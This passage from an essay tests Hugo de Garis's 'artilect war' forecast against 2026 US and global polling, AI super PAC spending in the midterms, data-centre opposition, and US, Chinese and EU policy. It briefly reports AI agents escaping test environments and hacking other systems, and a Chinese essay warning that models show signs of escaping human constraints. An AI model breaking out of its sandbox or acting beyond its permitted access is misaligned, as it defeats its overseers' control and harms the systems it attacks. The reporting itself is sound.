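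The lecture may also have changed some minds, though it is hard to know in which direction. De Garis was a Cosmist at heart, but he told his listeners that artilects might exterminate their grandchildren. He did not report how many people voted. In a room of 50 people drawn from an evenly divided public, a 40/60 result would not be unusual.

The yes-or-no question did not measure how strongly people held their views, so someone who leaned slightly towards yes counted the same as someone ready to die for the cause. De Garis noticed that most voters were "highly ambivalent", awed by artilects and horrified by the prospect of war. An even vote could therefore come from a group of undecided people, who would be unlikely to fight for either side.

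One advantage of the votes over polls is that de Garis's listeners had heard the arguments, while most people who answer a pollster have not. He expected many people to favour artilects once they understood what such machines could become. So far, Americans have instead become more concerned about AI. In 2021, about two Americans were more concerned than excited about AI for every one who was more excited than concerned. By 2026, as Roser notes, the ratio was more than five to one. But what people learned about in those five years was chatbots rather than artilects. A fairer test would present both sides of the argument to a random sample of the public and then ask them to vote.

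In 2001 de Garis did not fully trust the votes himself, since he expected fear to turn most people into Terrans.

### What Americans think of AI in general

In September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 American adults about the pace of AI development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent said it was too fast and 8 per cent too slow, while about a quarter thought it was about right. Seven months earlier, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) had found that 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly, while 16 per cent were not sure.

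Roser compared five other surveys, all of which chose respondents at random, and found more negative than positive answers in each. The table shows three of them alongside the AP-NORC poll.

| Pollster and dates in 2026 | US adults surveyed | Negative answer | Positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 19–23 March | 1,397 | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good | 34% expect more good than harm |
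| Pew, 22–28 June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited | 9% are more excited than concerned |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | 64% say AI is developing too fast | 8% say too slowly |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 | 17% call AI extremely bad for society | 2% call it extremely good |

The share of people who are positive about AI depends heavily on the question. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 37 per cent did. Quinnipiac asked people to weigh AI's harm against its good, and a third said the good was greater.

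These answers don't measure the size of de Garis's camps. Someone who says AI does more good than harm may be thinking of a translation app, and someone who says it is developing too fast may still want superhuman AI in 2060, once engineers have made it safe.

### Questions closer to superhuman AI

A few polls come closer to the question de Garis asked. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave Americans four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted the companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. So 77 per cent wanted some restraint, but most of them would let the work continue. Even the 30 per cent chose only a conditional halt, whereas a strict Terran would never accept that artilects were safe enough. CBS News'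 *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, asked 2,000 American adults specifically about superhuman AI in autumn 2025. About 64 per cent said that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The result is in line with Quinnipiac's, though a campaign group's poll deserves some suspicion. The 64 per cent combines people who would never build superhuman AI with those who would build it after enough testing. De Garis would have counted the first group as Terrans and, by his broad definition, many of the second as Cosmists.

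Support for rapid AI development seems to be higher when a poll question mentions foreign rivals. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll in which two in ten registered voters preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten preferred a careful approach. *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in Quinnipiac's September poll, 14 per cent put staying at the forefront of AI innovation above safety, and 81 per cent put safety first. The polls differ in other ways too, so the mention of China may not explain the difference. If it does, some people support rapid development because they want their country to win, and they might accept a limit if China accepted it too.

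Many Americans share the Terrans' fear. In the September poll, 38 per cent were very concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. But when the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting by themselves. Those more worried about people might be satisfied with better policing of who uses AI and for what.

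People can also be concerned about extinction from AI without expecting it or basing their vote on it. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. Twenty-seven per cent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all voters listed AI among their two most important issues. About 2 per cent of all voters did both, while 25 per cent thought extinction likely but didn't list AI.

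That 2 per cent is more useful for forecasting war than the 73 per cent who told Quinnipiac they were concerned. It still represents more than three million American voters, far more than any violent movement would need, though hardly any of them are likely to be violent. The number could rise quickly after the kind of disaster de Garis expected.

### Party, age and sex

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, but the size of the gap varies between polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said that AI was developing too fast. YouGov (2026) had found a much smaller gap at the end of May, when 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said the same. In Pew's June survey, 56 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI.

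Different pollsters use different samples and questions, so these results don't show that the gap quadrupled over the summer. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* provides better evidence of a widening gap, because it compares the same pollster's results over time. In 2023, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figure had risen to 61 per cent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 per cent. YouGov recruits volunteers for its surveys, so its exact percentages are less reliable than those from a random sample, but a change this large among liberals is probably real.

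The parties also differ in how strongly their voters feel. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. If this gap lasts, worry about superhuman AI could become part of being a Democrat, much as worry about climate change has. That would not divide the parties into de Garis's camps, because Republicans would not become Cosmists. More than half of them already think AI is developing too fast, and only about one in ten are more excited than concerned.

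Labow reports that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 per cent trusted neither party.

The evidence on age is contradictory. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, write that people under 30 were more concerned than people over 60. But Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to say the use of AI was moving too fast. The youngest adults may be thinking more about work, since Quinnipiac found in March that Generation Z was the most pessimistic about AI cutting jobs. Fox also found women more likely than men, and white voters more likely than others, to call the pace too fast. Based on those figures, a movement against AI would probably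 draw more women than men, whereas most violent political movements have consisted mainly of young men.

### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually negative about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults felt positive about AI than negative. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, an Ipsos survey of 32 countries, found that people in Asia and Latin America were more excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

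Using AI regularly does not seem to reassure people. People in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to be more fearful about the future, a pattern Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*). They may have more to lose, since many of them earn good salaries for the kind of office work that AI does best. Farmers and market traders in poorer countries may see AI mainly as a free source of advice.

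These surveys fit Geraci's view that attitudes to intelligent machines vary with culture, but they measure feelings about the AI people already know. Being excited about a chatbot that helps with homework doesn't mean accepting a risk of human extinction, so an excited Brazilian might vote no to de Garis's question as firmly as a worried American.

### AI researchers and successionists

Opinion among AI researchers is much closer to the even split that de Garis found. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. About 35 per cent thought slower progress over the next five years would be best for humanity's future, 38 per cent preferred faster progress, and 27 per cent the current speed. Many of the optimists were also worried. About two-thirds of the researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad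 ones, but 38 per cent or more, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

This may help explain the lecture votes, because people who go to hear an AI researcher probably resemble AI researchers more than the general public does. But the survey is three years old, and AI systems have improved so much since then that many of those researchers may have changed their minds.

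People who have ever worked in the technology industry seem about as concerned as Americans overall that some technology, not necessarily AI, will end the human race. YouGov found that 43 per cent of them had this concern, compared with 41 per cent of all Americans.

Estimates of the number of successionists are largely guesswork. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has recalled that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had discussed human extinction with considered it morally acceptable, and that about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. These figures come from his memory of conversations, not from a survey, and may be too high because people with startling opinions are easier to remember.

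Successionists, who want AI to replace humanity, must be rare among the public. About eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, which is hard to reconcile with successionism. Most of the other two in ten probably just think the matter is less urgent. The small share who say AI is developing too slowly doesn't show how many successionists there are either, since people can want faster development without wanting AI to replace humanity.

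If 5 per cent of American adults want superhuman AI as fast as possible, that is about 13 million people, most of whom would reject the label "Cosmist". They do not need a majority to get it built, because the leading AI companies already employ thousands of people to do the work. Opponents are more numerous, but they would need a government to stop the laboratories.

### One person in several camps

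A bookkeeper might use a chatbot every day to check invoices and write to clients. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that roughly one in four Americans use chatbots daily. If her firm has stopped replacing people who leave, she might also suspect that the chatbot will soon replace her. In a survey of 1,330 US citizens conducted in February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 41 per cent of people with jobs were worried about losing work or hours to AI. She might also think companies should stop developing more powerful AI until somebody can show that it is safe, a view that 30 per cent of Americans expressed in a Quinnipiac poll.

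If these three answers were unrelated, about 3 per cent of workers, or some five million Americans, would give all three. The true figure could be higher or lower, because people who use AI at work may be more worried about their jobs, or less worried about everything else.

A pollster could count the bookkeeper as a supporter or an opponent of AI, depending on the question. She might say that AI does more good than harm in her daily life, because it saves her an hour every afternoon, but she would also say that it is developing too fast. De Garis would have counted her as a Terran if she voted no at one of his lectures, even though she pays a monthly subscription to a company that is trying to build the machine she fears.

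Many people combine opinions in this way. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* describes an Ipsos poll in which 63 per cent of American adults said that AI products made them nervous and 63 per cent expected to use AI tools more. Those figures add up to 126 per cent, so at least 26 per cent must have said both. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah whom Ortutay and Sanders interviewed, uses AI to create assignments but wants the government to regulate the companies and protect children. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, fears that self-driving trucks will take over his work. He also mentioned the killer robots of the *Terminator* films, but thought he could do nothing to control what happened.

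The bookkeeper's vote would depend on what politicians offered her. She might prefer a candidate who promised to pay for her retraining without restricting the laboratories to one who would halt superhuman AI but do nothing about her job. At a public meeting about a new data centre, she might oppose both candidates because of her electricity bill. In Annenberg's survey, 49 per cent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area and 21 per cent supported it. They were far more evenly divided on this than on whether AI is developing too fast.

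De Garis's two camps would form only if superhuman AI mattered more to people than their wages, their bills and the usefulness of AI products. An attack by an AI system might have that effect. Losing a job might also push someone towards the Terrans, the camp opposed to superhuman AI, although a good new job could reverse that. De Garis wrote that billions of people would come to feel as torn about superhuman AI as he did, which is hard to reconcile with his forecast that they would divide into two armies.

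## How parties, companies and governments have lined up

In 2008 de Garis predicted that the argument over artilects would create Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg parties. No such party had formed in the United States by December 2026. The US Transhumanist Party, which the writer Zoltan Istvan founded in 2014, comes closest to a Cyborg party, but it has never won a seat in Congress.

The existing parties took up AI instead, and partly swapped positions on technology. Political Wire's *Democrats' Sudden Revulsion Toward Big Tech* (2026) quotes the journalist Michael Scherer, who recalls that Democrats presented themselves for decades as the party of the digital future while Republicans warned about censorship and centralised power. Scherer dates the change to January 2025, when technology billionaires attended President Trump's second inauguration, and thinks Trump's hostility to restrictions on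 AI made it permanent. Because the parties switched so quickly, they probably hold their positions less deeply than de Garis's camps hold theirs.

### Two networks with opposite aims

The people who build AI have also tried to influence elections by giving money to super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. Two networks of AI super PACs took part in the 2026 midterms, each with one arm supporting Democrats and another supporting Republicans.

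The larger network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to strike a similar measure, a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, from Trump's budget bill. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave the network $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its biggest donors.

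Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Its leader is Brad Carson, the former congressman who told Faggella's symposium that he wanted AI to be "just a tool". Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections.

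The AI industry is therefore divided. OpenAI's president and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, paid for opposing campaigns. Amodei and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, yet both their companies are trying to build superhuman AI, so de Garis would probably have called both men Cosmists. They differ over how closely the government should supervise the work. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in 2025 of spreading fear to obtain rules that would hurt smaller rivals. Strict rules might well have that effect, but they would also bind Anthropic, and its leaders were warning about the dangers of AI before they had a product to protect.

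The networks' biggest fight was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Sledge's total for the race is slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42 per cent of the $50.7 million the two networks spent on primaries. Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

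After that, the AI groups largely avoided spending on close contests. Sledge calculated that, by late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, thought the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres and AI systems "that no one asked for". Altman said the same month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

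### AI money and cryptocurrency money

Some accounts of the election use a much larger figure, $250 million, which includes money from cryptocurrency companies. It comes from Molly White, who runs the political spending tracker Tech Influence Watch. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) puts crypto's share at $170 million. The remaining $80 million is close to the $79 million that Stan gives for AI super PACs alone, which spread their money over 68 House and Senate seats.

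Combining the two industries' spending makes the AI groups look much more willing to spend in competitive races than they were. On election night, White's *Election results* listed $92.4 million of general-election money from both industries in those races. If Sledge's 5 per cent held for the AI groups' whole $79 million, they contributed only about $4 million of that.

Crypto groups suffered the most expensive defeat, spending more than $64 million on the Senate race in Ohio to keep out the Democrat Sherrod Brown, who won. Voters did hear about AI, because Brown had called his opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers", but the crypto industry's complaints about regulation are different from the AI industry's. The table separates crypto money from AI money in this race and nine others, using results from White (2026), *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*.

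| Race | Money from AI groups | Money from crypto groups | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | None listed | Over $64 million for Husted (R) or against Brown (D) | Husted lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Nearly $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | None listed | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | $810,000 for Rogers | Rogers lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in his primary | Over $200,000 for Marques or against his opponent | Marques lost |
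| Maine Senate | $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | None listed | Collins lost |
| Iowa Senate | $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (R) | $700,000 for Hinson | Hinson lost |
| Kansas Senate | $81,000 for Roger Marshall (R) | None listed | Marshall lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in her primary; $612,000 against her later | None listed | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in his primary | None listed | Evans lost to Rutinel |
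| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (R), in his primary | About $13.9 million for Ricketts or against his opponent | Ricketts won |

Stan puts the spending in South Carolina higher, at $4.8 million, and attributes it to two super PACs linked to Leading the Future. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline".

A candidate's party predicted these results better than the views of the AI group supporting the candidate. Public First, which wants stricter rules, backed the Republican who lost in Alabama and opposed the Republican who lost in Colorado. In the closest races, most Republicans that either network supported lost, according to a *Fortune* tally that Stan cites.

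Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats where the candidates would have won without help, and ended the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy. It buys or rewards loyalty cheaply and raises the win rate a super PAC can advertise. The crypto network Fairshake used it to report a success rate of roughly 92 per cent, but its candidates won only 10 of 18 competitive races. White's figures show that super PACs could reliably back winners, but not that their spending caused the wins.

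### How much AI mattered in a landslide

Both sides of the regulation debate said the result supported them. Public First called it "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, an appeal to her party, the Democratic congresswoman Trahan (2026) argues that voters backed limits on AI and that Democrats cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

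Adam Kovacevich heads Chamber of Progress, a trade group that Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple have backed. He saw "little evidence of a voter mandate to crack down on AI or data centers". His main evidence, quoted in *Tech Industry in Denial That the Midterms Show Everyone Hates Them* (Landymore, 2026), was that Democratic candidates for governor who opposed data-centre bans won more often than those who supported them. He thought people were confusing a vote against Trump with a vote against technology.

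He had a point about Trump. Democrats took both houses of Congress. They also won a Senate seat in Kansas for the first time since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means for*). Voters leaving the polls complained about the price of petrol and groceries, the conflict with Iran, and corruption (Newton, 2026, *The AI backlash needs a plan*). Many Democrats had attacked data centres, and because nearly every kind of Democrat did well, those attacks could look like a winning argument even if they hadn't swayed voters.

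Suppose a Democrat who campaigned against data centres gained eight percentage points on the party's previous result, while similar Democrats who ignored the subject gained seven. The issue would account for about one point of the gain, and the candidate might have won without it. To measure the effect, researchers would need to compare many pairs of otherwise similar districts. Kovacevich's comparison doesn't isolate the effect either, because candidates for governor in safely Democratic states may have felt less need to promise a ban.

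*Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI data centres a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. But when the *New York Times* and Siena asked voters shortly before the election to name their most important issue in their own words, fewer than 0.5 per cent named AI or data centres, against 22 per cent who named the economy. The two results are compatible, because a voter can call several issues major when a pollster lists them but can name only one as the most important.

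Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*, concluded that AI played a small but meaningful part in the election because it fed into worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. They also report that technology and AI ranked sixth among the topics of Democratic advertising, just ahead of crime. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. That is a Terran argument, but most of the other advertisements they describe were about money, such as tax breaks for data-centre developers.

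### Data centres and the alliance against them

Ballot measures give better evidence than congressional races because they separate the issue from the candidate's party. On the same day as the midterms, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres. They voted against the data centres in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) mentions Edgewater, Florida, where residents added a ban to the city's charter, and Perry, Ohio, where they placed financial and operating conditions on companies seeking tax breaks. But campaigners tend to call such votes where they expect to win, and 41 communities are a small part of the country.

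The movement had been growing for at least two years. Data Center Watch, a research project run by the security firm 10a Labs, published its first count in 2025 in *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed amid local opposition*. It found that opponents had blocked projects worth $18 billion and delayed others worth $46 billion, and it identified 142 activist groups in 24 states. In its next report, Data Center Watch counted $98 billion in blocked or delayed projects in the second quarter of 2025 alone, and 53 active groups in 17 states. The dollar figures need some caution because they include the full announced value of each project, and a delay may have several causes. They also predate most of the campaigning that led to the 2026 votes.

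Opposition to data centres comes from both left and right. In the first report, 55 per cent of the officials who had publicly opposed projects in their districts were Republicans and 45 per cent were Democrats. Republicans more often objected to tax incentives and strain on the electricity grid, while Democrats more often cited the environmental impact. Senator Bernie Sanders, a socialist, called for a national moratorium on new data centres in December 2025. In November 2026 Josh Hawley of Missouri became the highest-ranking Republican to support one.

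Candidates for higher office also adopted the cause. In Texas, which has roughly a quarter of the country's planned data-centre capacity, the Democrat Gina Hinojosa unseated Governor Greg Abbott after campaigning for an immediate moratorium. Republicans have used the issue too. A super PAC that Trump supports attacked Democrats for their ties to data centres. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45 per cent of planned new capacity.

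De Garis's Terrans would gain something from a national moratorium on data centres, because companies need them to train more capable AI. But the moratorium would not limit how intelligent a machine may be, and companies could build abroad. Newton adds that they might build in space, an idea Elon Musk called "pretty appealing" after the election. The alliance might also break up, since a data centre that paid its taxes would satisfy only some of the alliance's members.

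Newton, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, thinks Democrats won a mandate against data centres, billionaires and job losses without agreeing on what they wanted instead. He compares this with the years after 2016, when Congress repeatedly questioned social media companies but passed almost nothing, partly because nobody could agree on what "safe" meant.

### Campaigners, unions, accelerationists and the Pope

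The groups closest to de Garis's Terrans want governments to halt superhuman AI but disagree about how long the halt should last. Pause AI asks for an international treaty to stop the training of the most powerful systems until scientists know how to make them safe and the public can decide democratically what to do with them. Stop AI uses civil disobedience to press for a permanent ban. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a public statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, whereas a strict Terran would want the prohibition to be permanent.

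A few researchers want the companies to stop without waiting for a treaty. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, told Vox that Anthropic, OpenAI or both should halt now. He accepted that a pause by one company could not last long but thought it was "the right first step" for anyone doing something very dangerous. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project was glad that Amodei had proposed slowing down but annoyed that he seemed unwilling to do it alone. Their disagreement with Anthropic separates them from Public First, which wants safer AI development but relies on donors who profit from AI development.

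Populist conservatives oppose the same companies, often for different reasons. Steve Bannon of *War Room* signed the statement on superintelligence alongside the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and Susan Rice, who advised Presidents Obama and Biden. Hawley wants the data-centre moratorium, and James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI in his campaign. But in Kansas, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future bought an advertisement that promoted AI and warned that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate it "for their benefit".

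Unions mostly ask for a say in how employers use AI. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, wants workers to be able to bargain collectively over new systems and to have legal protection from surveillance and from decisions no human has reviewed. The Teamsters want laws that keep a human driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Construction unions have generally supported data centres, because their members build them. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists in favour of stronger AI rules, paid for the late campaign against Buckhout in North Carolina. None of these demands would prevent superhuman AI, although requiring human drivers would make some uses of it less profitable.

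Accelerationists mainly want governments not to interfere. Andreessen and the other donors to Leading the Future want a single, light set of national rules, while followers of Verdon's effective accelerationism would prefer hardly any. The Trump administration shared much of their programme, which gave them an advantage over their opponents. Few Americans tell pollsters that AI is developing too slowly, so accelerationists have depended on money and President Trump rather than on broad support from voters.

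Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to protecting the human person in the age of AI, according to *Newsweek*'s *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching* (November 2026). The encyclical, a letter setting out Catholic teaching for the whole Church, was published in May. In October Leo told a group of AI scientists that humans must keep control of decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, and that giving AI systems legal rights could obscure human responsibility. *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026) adds that he called for institutions, especially international ones, to put into practice ethical principles he considers largely known already.

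Cosmists who worship artilects could hardly accept this teaching, and neither could campaigners for AI rights. But Leo was telling scientists how to guide AI, which presumes that they will keep developing it. De Garis expected the clergy to spread the debate through sermons, and Leo, who leads more than a billion Catholics, has now spread it more widely than any campaign group could.

### Why de Garis expected soldiers to become Cosmists

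In 2001, de Garis reasoned that the world would have no global state or police force for several decades, and that the United States and China would spend the next half-century competing to be the most powerful nation. In his view, neither country's defence minister could let the other build more intelligent soldier robots, so both governments would pay for military AI, and the results would spread to commercial products. He found it hard to imagine what could stop this, "unless some mass political movement is formed".

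By 2008, Hugo de Garis had come to expect that China would overtake the United States. He thought American contempt for China's one-party government would make the rivalry worse, and that Cosmism would become "an entrenched philosophy" in both countries' defence departments.

American policy has followed the first half of this argument. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI as capable as people. Trump's 2025 AI plan is titled *Winning the Race*. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, told his department in a strategy memo that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment.

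The second half does not follow from the first. A general wants a weapon that obeys orders, and in 1990 de Garis defined an artilect as a machine that people cannot keep obedient. An officer may race to build powerful AI out of fear of China and still regard a machine that replaces humanity as the worst possible outcome. The argument is frightening because the race could produce such a machine anyway, even if no officer believed in Cosmism.

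Private companies built the leading AI models and armed forces then bought access to them, the reverse of what he expected. That gives commercial interests influence over the rivalry. In December 2025 Trump allowed the chip maker Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Hashim and colleagues cite a later report that Trump chose to do nothing after officials told him Chinese intelligence had targeted Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A government convinced that China must never catch up would have acted differently in both cases.

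*The Code War* (2026), an article in the military affairs magazine *Small Wars Journal*, rejects the race between the United States and China. It treats science fiction as a warning about that contest and calls for the two countries to cooperate on artificial general intelligence instead. The article does not represent either country's defence department, but it shows that the opposite of de Garis's "entrenched philosophy" can reach military readers.

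### Washington, Beijing and Brussels

In September 2026 the US government moved a little towards caution when Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

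The accord's name suggests a bigger change than its contents support. Trump's administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, including software that sorts email. In *What's In A Name?*, the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026) explains that an executive order told federal agencies to adopt the term without changing the legal definition of AI. An official who promises American leadership in "Super Intelligence" therefore may not mean superhuman AI.

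Trump signed the accord in the same month he blamed opposition to AI on a conspiracy involving China. De Garis expected governments to find themselves in a similar position, pulled one way by a foreign rival and the other by frightened voters. Voluntary audits are an easy way to respond to both, because they offer the public some reassurance without obliging any company to slow down.

Congress may ask for more when the new members take their seats in January 2027. Greg Casar, who chairs the House's progressive Democrats, called the election an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake". Hashim predicted that Congress would pass a law on the most advanced models within months and that Trump might sign it. Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump could also veto it. Overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives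 if everyone voted. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 senators and 261 representatives, and they would then still need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

China's government is also adding rules while it promotes the technology. In 2025 its cabinet set a target of more than 90 per cent use of AI-based devices and agents by 2030. On 3 November 2026 the country's economic planning agency said that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for every stage of a system's life, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. These standards could cover anything from a faulty chatbot to a machine that escapes control, and it is unclear from the announcement how strict they will be.

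The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

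The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials are quietly Cosmist, as Joe Allen inferred from a few speeches. The party would hardly print such a warning in its main journal if the idea were taboo. But the essay does not bind the armed forces, and fear of losing control might lead Beijing to seek an agreement with Washington, or to keep Chinese laboratories under closer party supervision while they continue the race.

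The European Union has the most legal power of the three. It also has the least reason to race, because the leading companies are American and Chinese. Its AI Act treats the largest general-purpose models as a possible "systemic risk" and requires their developers to assess and reduce that risk. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the Union's executive, has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

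The Commission may soon use those powers. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, in a story that Reuters relayed, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, October 2026) mentions lawyers who think an exemption for research puts such tests beyond the law's reach, which could make the case difficult. If they are right, European regulators could act once a company sells a dangerous model, but not while the company is still testing how dangerous it is.

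The United States, China and the European Union have not adopted a Cosmist position. American and Chinese leaders justify AI by what it will do for their own countries. None of the three has adopted a Terran position either. Auditors, safety standards and fines are meant to regulate companies that keep building more capable machines, whereas a Terran government would enforce a limit on the machines' intelligence.

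## Violence against AI companies and their supporters so far

De Garis expected a Terran fringe to sabotage AI companies and then kill some of their leaders, while leading researchers hired bodyguards. By December 2026, some of this had begun. Vandals smashed windows at an AI institute in Montreal, someone shot at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre, and prosecutors accused a man of trying to murder the head of OpenAI. Nobody died in these attacks, and only the alleged murder attempt has a clearly Terran motive.

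In *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, McCabe (2026) examines how earlier terrorist causes emerged to consider whether such attacks could be the start of a new one. The answer depends largely on which attacks should be grouped together.

### Which attacks count

The United States has no official public database of domestic terrorism, so researchers compile their own and must decide what to include. CSIS's *Left-Wing Terrorism and Political Violence in the United States*, an earlier study, covers 750 attacks and plots from January 1994 to July 2025. Daniel Byman of CSIS said in an article carried by LAist that the team focused on risk to life, so drawing a swastika on a synagogue would not count. By that standard, a firebomb or a gunshot would probably count, but the broken windows in Montreal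 would not.

That is too strict for testing de Garis's forecast, because he expected sabotage as well as assassinations. But counting every attack on a machine that uses AI would include too much. A crowd in San Francisco burned a driverless Waymo taxi in February 2024, and people burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids. The same year, arsonists attacked Tesla cars and dealerships, many of them angry about Elon Musk's work for President Trump. Musk also owns an AI company, but these attacks are weak evidence of whether people will fight over AI.

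The table lists only attacks on people and buildings connected with AI, plus one attack on a power network in which the attackers cited AI as a reason.

| Date in 2026 | Target | What happened | Most likely motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Berlin's electricity network | Arsonists burned power cables | General hostility to technology |
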